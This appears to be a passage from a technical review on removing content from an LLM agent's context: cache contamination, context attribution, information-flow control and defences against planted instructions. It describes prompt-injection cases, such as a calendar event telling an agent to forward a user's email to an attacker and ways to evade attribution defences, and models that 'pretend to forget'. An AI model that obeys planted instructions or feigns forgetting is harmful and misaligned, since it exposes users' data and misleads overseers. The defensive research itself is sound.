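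To find where the old decision comes from, Li copied vectors from the clean run into the stale cache, one position at a time, and ranked the later positions by their effect. In three models, copying the eight most influential positions together recovered 74% to 79% of the decision, while copying eight random ones recovered at most 3.5%. In a typical case, the influential positions were punctuation at the end of the rule and words of the instruction just before the decision. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which Li tested on a different task. Copying the top eight positions recovered about 95% of the decision, and copying eight random ones recovered about half.

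*Contiguity, Not Importance* (Mao, Mackey and Lin, 2026) tested whether cleaning only those eight positions is enough, using documents in which one fact had changed. Copying clean vectors into the eight most influential positions restored 0.92 to 0.97 of the model's preference for the new answer over the old one. Recomputing the same positions inside the stale cache restored only 0.01 to 0.21, because a recomputed vector attends to neighbours that still encode the old fact and so encodes it again. The clean vectors came from a full run on the corrected text, which a partial repair is meant to avoid. Li's 0.74 to 0.79 therefore shows where the influence is, but not that it can be removed with little computation.

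The later entries must hold more than a copy of the field for the model to look up when it decides, because they can change the action even when the field stays the same. Li's main control keeps the field fixed and changes one word in the rule, so that the rule applies to the other role and the correct action flips. Copying the later entries from one run into the other carried over the whole flip (0.998 to 1.009), while copying the entries of the changed word carried over none of it (−0.007 to 0.007).

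This control does not rule out that the vectors still hold a copy of the changed word from the rule, but another of Li's measurements makes that explanation unlikely. In an experiment that varied the correct action independently of the field, a linear classifier could predict that action from a later token's vectors. The correct action depends on whether the role in the field matches the role in the rule. A classifier that only adds up weighted numbers cannot detect a match from separate copies of the two words, so the model must already have compared them.

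Two further controls examined when the model stores the conclusion and whether it relies on it. The classifier could read the conclusion from the later token about a third of the way up the layers, while the choice at the decision token settled only about three quarters of the way up. Li also inserted later cache entries from a run with the opposite conclusion, leaving the field and everything before it intact. The model followed the inserted entries even though it could still attend to the field, which supported the other conclusion.

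If the travel agent works the same way, the tokens after the traveller's profile may encode something like "stay near a hospital" long before turn 7, as long as earlier text had established that the agent would have to book a hotel. Deleting the medical sentence would not affect that conclusion, and an operator could not find it by searching the transcript, because it does not yet appear in the text.

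### Cutting out only the target

Yao and colleagues tried this deletion on agents. They removed the target's span from the cache, kept all later entries, and gave the agents tasks that invited them to use the target. They ran 30 episodes in each of three test suites: AgentDojo (resistance to planted instructions), LongMemEval (long-term memory), and ToolSandbox (tool use).

| | AgentDojo | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | Distance from the twin's actions |
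|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Target's span cut out | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The first three columns give the share of episodes in which the target leaked into an answer, a tool call or a memory entry. Cutting out the span reduced leakage substantially on AgentDojo but barely on ToolSandbox. It also moved the agents' actions further from the twin's than leaving the span in place did. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gap in the middle of the context, which leaves a state that the model processes incorrectly. An operator who makes this cut may therefore get an agent that still leaks and also works less well.

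Yao and colleagues attribute the leakage to the surrounding entries, which the model computed while attending to the target. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the text after the target included the agent's own answers and, in some suites, summaries and plans, which may state the target outright. A related test suggests that such text matters a great deal. Agents that had lost the target but kept everything derived from it leaked in no episodes when they had not yet written anything based on it. Once they had written an answer, a plan and a summary, they leaked in 33% to 97% of episodes. The ablation shows that cutting out the span is unsafe for a working agent, but not how much of the leakage comes from the cached vectors and how much from the text.

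### When hiding the source is enough

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports cases in which the later entries make little difference. In one test, the context gave a rule assigning a delivery route to each of two zones. It then gave an old zone, a note stating the route for that zone, and an update to the zone. Asked for the current route, six of eight models were right every time, whether the old zone was visible, hidden, or hidden with all later entries recomputed, so recomputation had no errors to correct. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 36% of cases with everything visible, 92% with the old zone hidden, and 100% after recomputation. It also reached 100% with both the old zone and the note hidden and nothing recomputed, so the last few errors may have come from the note's text.

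These results are evidence against the claim that contaminated entries always spoil the next answer. They are weaker evidence that the entries are clean, because an outdated fact can remain in the cache without affecting the answer.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked about the old facts directly. One of the 600 histories names Mike Mignola, an employee of Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien. It also lists Andrew Stanton as an employee of Pixar, and a later record names Stanton as the creator instead. The software hides the record that names Mignola as the creator, which linked Abe Sapien to Dark Horse Comics, but leaves the company's name visible. The question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

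| Model | Old record hidden, later entries kept | Old record hidden, later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Recomputation kept every token at its original position, so a shift in positions cannot explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues count the drop as a loss because they want a memory that can still answer questions about the past. For someone removing a secret, the same drop of 20 to 41 percentage points measures how much the later entries revealed. Recomputation also raised accuracy on questions about the current facts, from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The gain in Llama-3.2-3B was too small to distinguish from zero.

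Contamination seems to matter most when an answer combines the target with later text. Mao and colleagues tested this difference. When a question asked for the changed fact itself, refreshing the fact's own entries was enough. When the changed fact was an alias that determined which of two unchanged later rows held the answer, refreshing the alias and 32 random later positions recovered less than 0.08 of the preference for the new answer. Similarly, Li found that refreshing the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63 of the decision when the question was close to a word-for-word lookup, but almost nothing when the model had to apply a rule.

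It also matters whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. In Li's tests, Qwen3-8B ignored a refreshed field when it answered at once, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it went back to the field and recovered the right decision every time. In one recorded case this took 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 after a clean prefill. The result is less encouraging for removing content than for correcting it, because a deleted sentence leaves no new value for the model to find and nothing that could contradict the conclusion already stored after it.

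All these measurements used text that nobody had designed to leave a trace. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can build a hostile input that still has an effect after it is removed from view, although the ordinary hostile inputs in the study had no effect once removed. An operator removing a planted instruction therefore cannot assume that its influence will fade as quickly as that of harmless text.

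## Finding out which content influenced an output

If the medical sentence made no difference to the hotel booking, the travel agent's operator might remove only that sentence and keep the later turns. Context attribution tries to determine this by estimating how much each part of the context contributed to an output. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution as finding the text that caused the model to generate a statement, whereas a citation points to text that supports the statement. The hotel's description may support the words "well located" even if the medical sentence caused the choice of hotel.

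### Leaving one part out

The most direct method deletes one part of the context and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write this leave-one-out score for part $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software feeds it the old one, reads off the probability of each token and adds up the logarithms. Suppose the agent books the hotel near the hospital with probability 0.8 when it can read the medical sentence and 0.3 when it can't. The sentence then scores $\log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98$. A score of zero would mean that deleting the sentence left the probability of this booking unchanged.

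Scoring every part takes one pass through the model per part, plus one with the full context. With hundreds of sentences, this can take far more computation than writing the answer did, so Liu and colleagues propose several ways to reduce it. The software can reuse the KV cache for the text before the deleted part, which halves the work and leaves the scores unchanged. It can also score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the best few. On questions that require several documents, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. A small model from the same family can also replace the large one, or discard the parts that obviously don't matter. Small models that discarded half of the parts still kept 90% of the important ones. Together, these methods can reduce the computation needed for attribution by a factor of more than 300, and make attribution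 about 30 times faster than generating the response.

### Fitting a line to random deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete many parts at once. Their method, ContextCite, splits the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences, and draws random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of ones and zeros, in which a zero marks a part for deletion. For each vector the software deletes the marked parts, feeds the model its old response and records the response's probability $f(v_k)$. It then converts the probability to a logit, $g = \log\frac{f}{1-f}$, because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1 but a straight line can. Finally it fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights:

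$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(g(v_k) - b - w \cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of part $i$. The lasso penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the fit can succeed with fewer deletions than there are parts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

The shortcut works because usually only a few sentences matter much. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant only if deleting it changes the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. A sentence that raised the chance of booking a particular hotel from 30% to 55% would not count. A zero weight is also weak evidence that a sentence had no effect, because the zero may come from the penalty rather than the data.

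### Two passages that each suffice

By turn 7 the travel agent's context contains the medical sentence and also the agent's own summary, with the line "should stay close to medical care". Suppose that either one is enough to send the agent to the hospital district:

| What the context contains | Probability of the hotel near the hospital |
|---|---|
| Sentence and summary line | 0.8 |
| Sentence only | 0.8 |
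| Summary line only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.3 |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero because deleting either one alone doesn't change the probability. Deleting both cuts it to 0.3, so the zero scores don't mean that the passages had no influence.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. They average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The sentence raises the log-probability by 0.98 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added after the summary line, so the sentence and the summary line each get 0.49. ContextCite also splits the credit here. It gives each passage a weight of 1.12, half of the total change in the logit, before the penalty shrinks the weights. But the fitted line then wrongly predicts that deleting one passage would lower the probability.

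Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each added part. *TokenShapley* (2025) still applies them to single tokens, so that a reader can trace one word or number in an answer to words in the source. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses sentences to keep the number of combinations manageable, and scores each subset of sentences by the average log-probability of the original response.

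Even an exact Shapley value would understate the role of the medical sentence, because all these methods treat the agent's own notes as independent sources. The agent wrote the summary line because of the medical sentence, so that sentence is responsible for the whole 0.98. A provenance graph records what each step read instead of estimating it, so it would at least show that the agent wrote the summary after reading the sentence and that the summary could depend on it.

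### What a low score leaves open

Better estimates wouldn't solve this problem. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give the first of two recent guarantees that come with a proof. Their algorithm estimates the leave-one-out values of all $n$ parts, with an error of order $\varepsilon$ and a fixed probability of success, using

$$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

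evaluations of the model. The number of evaluations stops growing with the length of the context once $n$ is large. The algorithm turns parts down gradually instead of deleting them. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the first-order effect of every part at once, and random directions supply estimates of the higher-order terms. The proof assumes "stability", which means that those higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the context.

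Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Reducing the error therefore requires more evaluations, and at some point the operator might as well delete each part in turn. Their experiment is deliberately tiny, with one question, twelve passages and a model with a billion parameters. The higher-order terms shrank in that experiment, as the assumption requires. But even a perfect estimate would be zero for both the sentence and the summary line in the earlier example.

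A leave-one-out score also measures a sentence's effect only on the response the agent happened to give. Say the agent chooses among hotels A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after reading the sentence, while its twin's probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the agent picks A, the sentence scores zero, although it changes what the agent would do in one run out of ten. The restaurant at turn 9 would need its own score, and so would the answer to every question somebody might ask the agent next week. The field's usual tests don't cover this, since according to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) they check whether scores reflect "context contributions to the original response". Exact removal, by contrast, requires the agent to match its twin on every later input.

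Small scores can also hide a large effect. If ten notes repeat the medical fact and any one of them is enough, each gets a Shapley value of 0.098, and an operator who ignores everything below 0.1 will keep all ten. An attacker can exploit this redundancy without knowing anything about the model, by planting the same instruction on two pages the agent reads. Both copies may then score zero under leave-one-out.

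Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, prove an upper bound on influence, and a computer has checked the proof. They leave the passage in place, add random noise of variance $\tau$ to the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, and ask how much the next token reveals about that noise. Their measure is mutual information, which is zero only if the token and the noise are independent. For noise $U$ and next token $Y$,

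$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M) + o(\tau), \qquad M = J^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) W J$$

Here $J$ describes how the model's final internal vector responds to a small change in the passage, $W$ converts that vector into a score for each token, and $p$ contains the resulting probabilities. The error term $o(\tau)$ goes to zero faster than $\tau$. The bound therefore holds for tiny changes to one passage in one prompt, but it doesn't cover deleting a sentence, which is a large change.

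The middle factor in $M$ is another problem. With only two possible tokens, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the two are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. A planted instruction that works so well that the next token is almost certain can therefore receive a low value. This matters less when the measure is used to rank passages against each other, as Štorek and colleagues do. In the two-token case, the factor is the same for every passage and doesn't change the ranking.

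The measure works well for ranking, at least for planted instructions. In the running example, a recruiting agent reads a CV containing an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction gets 82 bits, the employer's actual hiring criteria 27 and the rest of the text 16. Štorek and colleagues then tested whether the ranking could distinguish runs in which an agent broke the rules from runs in which it did not. They counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens belonged to the planted or private text. Given one run of each kind, this count identified the violation about 91% of the time on AgentDojo and 92% on another set of injection attacks. On AgentDAM, which tests for leaks of private information, it was right only 75% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The lower accuracy is the relevant one for an operator looking for the effects of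 a diagnosis.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave nearly the same detection results as the 120-billion-parameter model whose runs it analysed, with F1, a common measure of detection quality, differing by at most 0.7 points. The method therefore needs little compute and can be used on models whose internals are hidden. However, the ranking mostly reflects features of the text that many models respond to. An operator can use it to decide where to look, but it is poor evidence about the state of one particular agent.

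### Answering again from permitted parts only

An attribution score can instead guide the generation of a new answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a system in which every document carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted". The cautious rule gives an answer the strictest label found anywhere in the context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this rule sound but possibly too conservative, since one untrusted web page makes everything after it untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes finding a better approach as an open problem.

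Siddiqui and colleagues let the model answer once with the full context. Their software then looks for a less restrictive label $L'$ and keeps only the documents that it permits, written $C_{|L'}$. The label is acceptable if the original answer $y$ remains almost as likely:

$$U\big(p(y \mid x, C)\big) - U\big(p(y \mid x, C_{|L'})\big) \le \lambda$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $U$ measures how well the model predicts the answer, and $\lambda$ is the tolerated loss. Up to this point the method is ordinary attribution, and Siddiqui and colleagues accept that an attacker could mislead it. In the last step, however, the software discards the original answer, runs the model again on the permitted documents alone, and returns only the new answer. If the attribution was wrong, the new answer may be worse, but the excluded documents were not in the context that produced it.

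In the largest search, each question came with 14 documents, each with a different label, and several combinations could supply the answer. With the older Llama-2 models, the method found exactly the right combinations 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, the smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where an improvement was possible. Of 40 conversations with a tool-using agent, 20 allowed a better label, and the method found it in 17 or 19 of them, depending on the model. The new answers stayed close to the reference answers.

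Yet the new answer can still depend on an excluded document, because that document was in the context when the software chose which ones to permit. Suppose the context also holds two hotel guides with different labels, one for the hospital district and one for the station district. With the medical sentence present, the agent's first answer is the hotel near the hospital. The software finds that the hospital guide alone makes this answer likely, so it drops the medical sentence and the station guide and runs the model again. The agent picks the same hotel. Without the medical sentence, the first answer would have been the hotel by the station, and the software would have kept the station guide instead. The medical sentence therefore still determines which guide the model reads in the second run, even though the sentence itself has been removed.

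The number of possible selections limits the size of this leak. If the labels are just "public" and "secret", there is only one reduced context, and the choice reveals at most one bit per answer. With 14 separately labelled documents there are $2^{14}$ subsets, so the choice can reveal up to 14 bits. Ten bits are enough to single out one condition among a thousand. Information-flow research has long treated such choices as leaks. In *SPA* (2026), an action whose execution depends on restricted data inherits the restriction. Under that rule, the regenerated answer would get back the label the procedure had just removed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that leaks through a program's choices can be made efficient, so an attacker who gets many turns could extract a lot of information this way.

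The gap closes if nobody consults the excluded content when choosing what to keep. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when the system knows in advance which label the answer must have, it can skip the search and retrieve only permitted documents. An operator removing a named target could similarly leave out the target and everything derived from it, regardless of the scores. But the decision to rerun must not depend on the booking either, or selective reruns will reintroduce bias.

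### Checking an agent after every tool result

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, apply the same idea of rerunning to planted instructions, while the agent is still at work. Each time a tool returns something, the software saves the agent's state and asks whether the next proposed action depends on instructions hidden in the tool results. It answers with up to four trial runs, in which no tool call is actually carried out:

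| Trial run | User's request | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As given | As received |
| Masked | Replaced by a fixed probe | As received |
| Masked and sanitised | Replaced by a fixed probe | Suspect passages deleted |
| Original and sanitised | As given | Suspect passages deleted |

The probe prompts the model to determine whether the tool result contains text meant to direct the agent and, if so, to quote the passages and state the action they call for. The software then finds the quoted passages in the tool result and deletes them to produce the sanitised version.

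It then compares actions by tool name and arguments. For the agent's proposed action $a$, the main score is

$$S^L = \hat p_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat p_{\text{original, sanitised}}(a)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that produced $a$. With one deterministic run of each kind, $S^L$ is 1 if the action disappears once the suspect passages are gone. A second score checks whether the action named under the probe disappears too. If both are positive, the software raises an alarm. It also raises one if the scores drift towards outside control over three successive tool results, or if the agent proposes an action that a recent probe exposed. The agent then carries on from the sanitised context, with its proposed action revised to fit.

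In one test, a user asks the agent to schedule a lunch, and the description of a calendar event contains an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The probe reveals this plan at the first tool result. But the agent's next two steps, looking up a contact and creating the event, stay the same without the planted text, so the software allows them. After the third tool result, the agent proposes to read the unread email. That proposal does not appear in the sanitised run, so the software raises an alarm, and the agent finishes booking the lunch without opening the email.

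Zhang and colleagues ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo against each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. They compared AgentSentry with two other recent defences based on attribution. CausalArmor deletes pieces of untrusted text to estimate their influence and sanitises the pieces that have too much. AttriGuard reruns the agent for each proposed tool call with a weakened version of the outside content. The ranges below cover the three models.

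| | Attacks that succeeded | User's task done despite the attack | Harmless tasks disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

None of the 949 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate on attacks like these could still be as high as 0.39% per model (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Much of the benefit to the user comes from continuing from the sanitised context. In one group of office tasks, agents completed 92% under attack, compared with 55% when the software stopped at the alarm. The checks increase the average running time on harmless tasks from 17 to 38 seconds.

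In harder tests, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. These tests put 3 to 24 steps between the planted text and its effect, or delivered the text through memory or in pieces. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks specifically to defeat AgentSentry. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent and two still worked on a defended one. Those two presented a false recipient address as an ordinary fact.

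A sanitised agent may not be in the same state as its twin. The software doesn't roll back earlier steps, so a note that the agent wrote before the alarm remains, and Zhang and colleagues list such leftovers among the method's limits. The comparison also ignores any text that accompanies a tool call. The model that reads the planted text also quotes the passages to delete, so an attacker has some influence over the repair. When Zhang and colleagues halved the length of each deleted passage, six of the 19 attacks succeeded instead of two. The medical sentence would probably not be deleted, because it contains no instructions and the probe looks only for text that does.

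## Telling the model to forget, and testing whether it did

The personnel office has told the travel agent's operator exactly which sentence to remove, so the operator doesn't need to search for it and can write to the agent, "Please forget what you read about the traveller's health." The message takes a few dozen tokens, and the operator can send it through any chat interface. Researchers have studied several versions of this idea, but the one with the most familiar name, in-context unlearning, was meant for a different problem.

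### Unlearning by prompt

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a way to counteract training data without changing a model's weights. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on credit records, including one that gives Alice's net worth, her zip code and the score "positive", and Alice asks for her record to be deleted. From then on, the software starts every prompt with Alice's record, but with a different score picked at random, then adds a few other training records with their correct scores before the query. The false score lowers the confidence that the model gained from training on Alice's record, and the correct records keep the false one from distorting the model's other answers.

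With only two correct records, the false label had too strong an effect on the model, and an observer could detect the deleted record more easily than if nobody had tried to delete it. Four or six worked best.

The observer here is a statistical test, which asks whether a model that trained on Alice and then received the prompt looks different from one that never trained on her. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on random samples of the data, so that some had seen the records in question and some had not. They then compared the models' losses on those records:

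$$\hat\Lambda = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_{U}\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_{S\setminus S_f}\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}$$

$S_f$ is the set of records to forget, and $\ell$ is the loss of model $f$ on input $x$ with label $y$. The numerator uses the distribution of losses among models that trained on the records and then got the prompt, and the denominator uses the distribution among models that never trained on them. If the prompt worked perfectly, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the models that never trained on the records would also flag only 1% of the models that did. On a question-answering dataset, the test flagged 2.47% of the trained models before any attempt at removal and 1.40% after the prompt for ten records. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

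The test is good because it compares the model with a version that never had the data. But the prompt is no use to the travel agent, because it would put the medical sentence back into the context, next to a false statement about the traveller's health.

Removing a fact from the weights wouldn't help either. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that a model that has unlearned a fact should still be able to use it when a user supplies it in the prompt. Existing unlearning methods damage this ability, and the paper adds a training term that restores it. On one small model, the average score for answers based on supplied facts rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1. A model that meets this standard would read the medical sentence and use it like any other.

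### Asking for silence

Yao and colleagues, who gave agents this plain request before an ordinary task, counted the episodes in which the target still turned up in an answer, tool call or memory entry:

| | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Told to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |

The instruction clearly makes an agent less likely to disclose something it has read. The zero in the last column is misleading because it comes from AgentDojo, whose tasks never required the target. The instruction also didn't bring the agents' tool calls closer to the twin's. The difference was 0.39 with the instruction and 0.37 with no removal.

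Older work on small models suggests how a model can withhold information it still has. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer "forgot" when a question touched on a word that the prompt had marked for forgetting. For example, when asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model was supposed to answer "forgot" if the prompt had marked "Paris", but answer normally if it had marked "Japan". The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 85% of the questions that called for "forgot" right, and 80% of the unrelated ones. Without fine-tuning, but with five worked examples in the prompt, the model answered "forgot" in 90% of the cases that called for it, but got only 25% of the unrelated questions right because it answered "forgot" to almost everything.

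Takashiro and colleagues examined the model with the logit lens, which converts its internal vector after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. While the model processed the end of the question, "Paris" was already the most likely token in the middle layers, and "Forgot" overtook it only in the final layer. Takashiro and colleagues therefore wrote that such models "pretend to forget".

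The lens can miss information that is still in the model. In one variant, the researchers trained only the last layer of Llama 2, and the lens then found no trace of the answer in any layer. That training left the earlier layers unchanged, so it cannot have removed anything from them. The experiment also tested facts from the model's original training, whereas the medical sentence is in the agent's context. Russinovich's experiment is better evidence for content in the context. In it, a classifier recovered hidden text from a model that denied having seen it.

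Newer models also do poorly at selective forgetting. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, built 2,000 conversations in which a model has to drop some information and keep the rest. Advanced models did well when there was nothing to drop but much worse when there was. A better memory did not make a model better at forgetting. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, similarly found in a simpler setting that a model retrieves the latest value of a quantity less reliably the more outdated values it has read.

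### Text that should not count

*Reading Too Much Into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether harmless text that gives a model no reason to change its mind still affects it when it has been reminded to stay objective. In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards, and the model must choose between trying it on ten sets first and using it on all eighty. Before choosing, the model reads a report about procedures in unrelated workshops and repair depots. In one version of the report the procedures kept failing, and in the other they ran smoothly.

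Across 24 such tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took the less cautious option 50.5% of the time when it had read nothing, and 0.5% of the time after reading about failures. All eight models switched their majority choice between the reports of failure and the reports of success. Qwen3-32B, the only model that Zheng and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, reacted more strongly to the reports when it reasoned, although the increase was clear only for the reports of success.

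They then gave five open-weight models the reminder "When using external information, evaluate it critically." It appeared to cut the effect of the failure reports by 37%. But the reminder also changed the choices of models that had read no report. Adding the measured effects to the baselines gives these average rates for the less cautious option:

| | No report | Report of failures | Report of success |
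|---|---|---|---|
| Without reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| With reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% |

The 37% comes from comparing rates within the second row, where the gap is 8.9 points instead of 14.1. This is the wrong comparison for removal, because the twin received neither the report nor the reminder. Its rate is the 42.7% in the top left. After the report of failures, the model is 14.1 points from the twin without the reminder and 17.3 points away with it. After the report of success, the reminder reduces the distance from 21.5 points to 14.4. In both cases the reminder mostly makes the model more cautious, so whether it helps depends on which way the report had pushed the model.

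Zheng and colleagues call the underlying problem "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". Their reminders didn't include an instruction to ignore anything, so adding one might have worked better.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used language models as judges to score texts from 0 to 5. Some judges also saw a note saying that the text was a revision and giving a score for the earlier version, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. On one summary, the note lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43. When the researchers also told it to "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata", the average fell by 0.46.

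Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the invented score was higher. The warning removed that effect, but the model still gave the text a lower score because a note was present. Similarly, an agent told to ignore a medical sentence might stop reacting to the particular illness but still treat its traveller as ill.

Here too, the warning shifted the judge's scores even without a note, from 4.25 to 4.50. After seeing the note, the judge gave 3.82 without the warning and 4.04 with it. The warning therefore halved the gap to the untouched judge's 4.25, but the note still lowered the score by about as much as before (0.46 with the warning, 0.43 without). The two errors partly cancelled because the warning raised scores and the note lowered them. On a different text, they might have added up.

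### When a warning works

Some warnings work much better. In a second experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort messaging campaigns into three compliance categories and measured its accuracy against human labels. A wrong earlier label in the prompt lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. The label still changed some answers. With the warning, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on seven of the 163 campaigns it had classified correctly when no label was shown, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning.

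Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a larger improvement. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had already replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and some also saw a line from a register that wrongly listed the old document as still in force. The numbers are out of 24 outdated citations:

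| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the wrong register line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, though Claude's improvement was too small to be statistically clear. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms about documents that were still valid returned along with the catches. These made the judges less accurate, but they are encouraging as evidence that the register's influence was removed, because judges that never saw the register raised them too.

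The documents probably explain much of this success. They contained the evidence for the right answer, so a judge that did not rely on the register could work the answer out again. The travel agent's context contains no comparable evidence of which hotel it would have chosen without the medical sentence.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, supplied that missing evidence. Models often side with the user in a dispute, so the researchers had a second copy of the model judge the same dispute with the labels "my side" and "their side" replaced by random letters, then showed its verdict to the first copy. The two models they tested adopted the blinded verdict in 85% and 79% of cases. Some bias remained, though much less than after any simple instruction. An operator who can run the blinded copy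 would do better to use its verdict without consulting the other copy.

A correction can be made of specially trained tokens instead of ordinary words. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a few such tokens to cancel a false fact planted in a prompt. With these tokens in the prompt, models returned to their original answer more than 80% of the time, which still leaves up to one answer in five influenced by the planted fact.

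### Why no wording can guarantee it

The limit on all these methods is that an instruction at the end of the context cannot change anything computed before it. If the cache holds $n$ tokens and the instruction has $m$, the update is

$$(k_1,v_1),\dots,(k_n,v_n) \;\longrightarrow\; (k_1,v_1),\dots,(k_n,v_n),\,(k_{n+1},v_{n+1}),\dots,(k_{n+m},v_{n+m})$$

in every layer. The target's entries are still there, and so are the entries of later tokens that had already absorbed some of its influence. The twin has neither these nor the instruction. The agent's state was different from the twin's before the request, and now it differs in one more way. Asking an agent to delete an entry from its long-term memory has the same gap, since it changes a file and leaves the running context alone.

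The instruction can still affect behaviour, because later tokens attend to it and may then give the target less weight. For example, lowering the target's attention score by 5 divides its weight relative to other tokens by about 148. A weight that small might be harmless in practice, but the reduction applies only to the text that follows in that run. The next question may raise the score again, especially a question about what the agent was told to forget.

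A guarantee would have to cover all such questions. Write $I$ for the instruction and $x$ for any text the agent might read afterwards, and the requirement is

$$P(\cdot \mid R_T, I, x) = P(\cdot \mid R_T^{-z}, x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The transformer architecture does not guarantee that a model told to forget a text will be uninfluenced by it. Any guarantee would depend on billions of learned weights and have to hold for an unlimited number of possible texts, and tests can sample only a few of them. Training a model to obey such instructions can raise the success rate, but tests still can't show that it will succeed on every text. Appending a correction to the cache, as some repair methods do, also leaves the old entries in place.

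To obey, the model also has to identify what it should ignore, so it must attend to the target or to the request's description of it. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, mentioning a product was often enough to make models more likely to choose it. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and they also read reviews of irrelevant features such as the packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17.1.

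An instruction to ignore content may not last as long as the content itself. When the software compacts the context, the model may write a summary that keeps the line "should stay close to medical care" but drops the request to ignore it.

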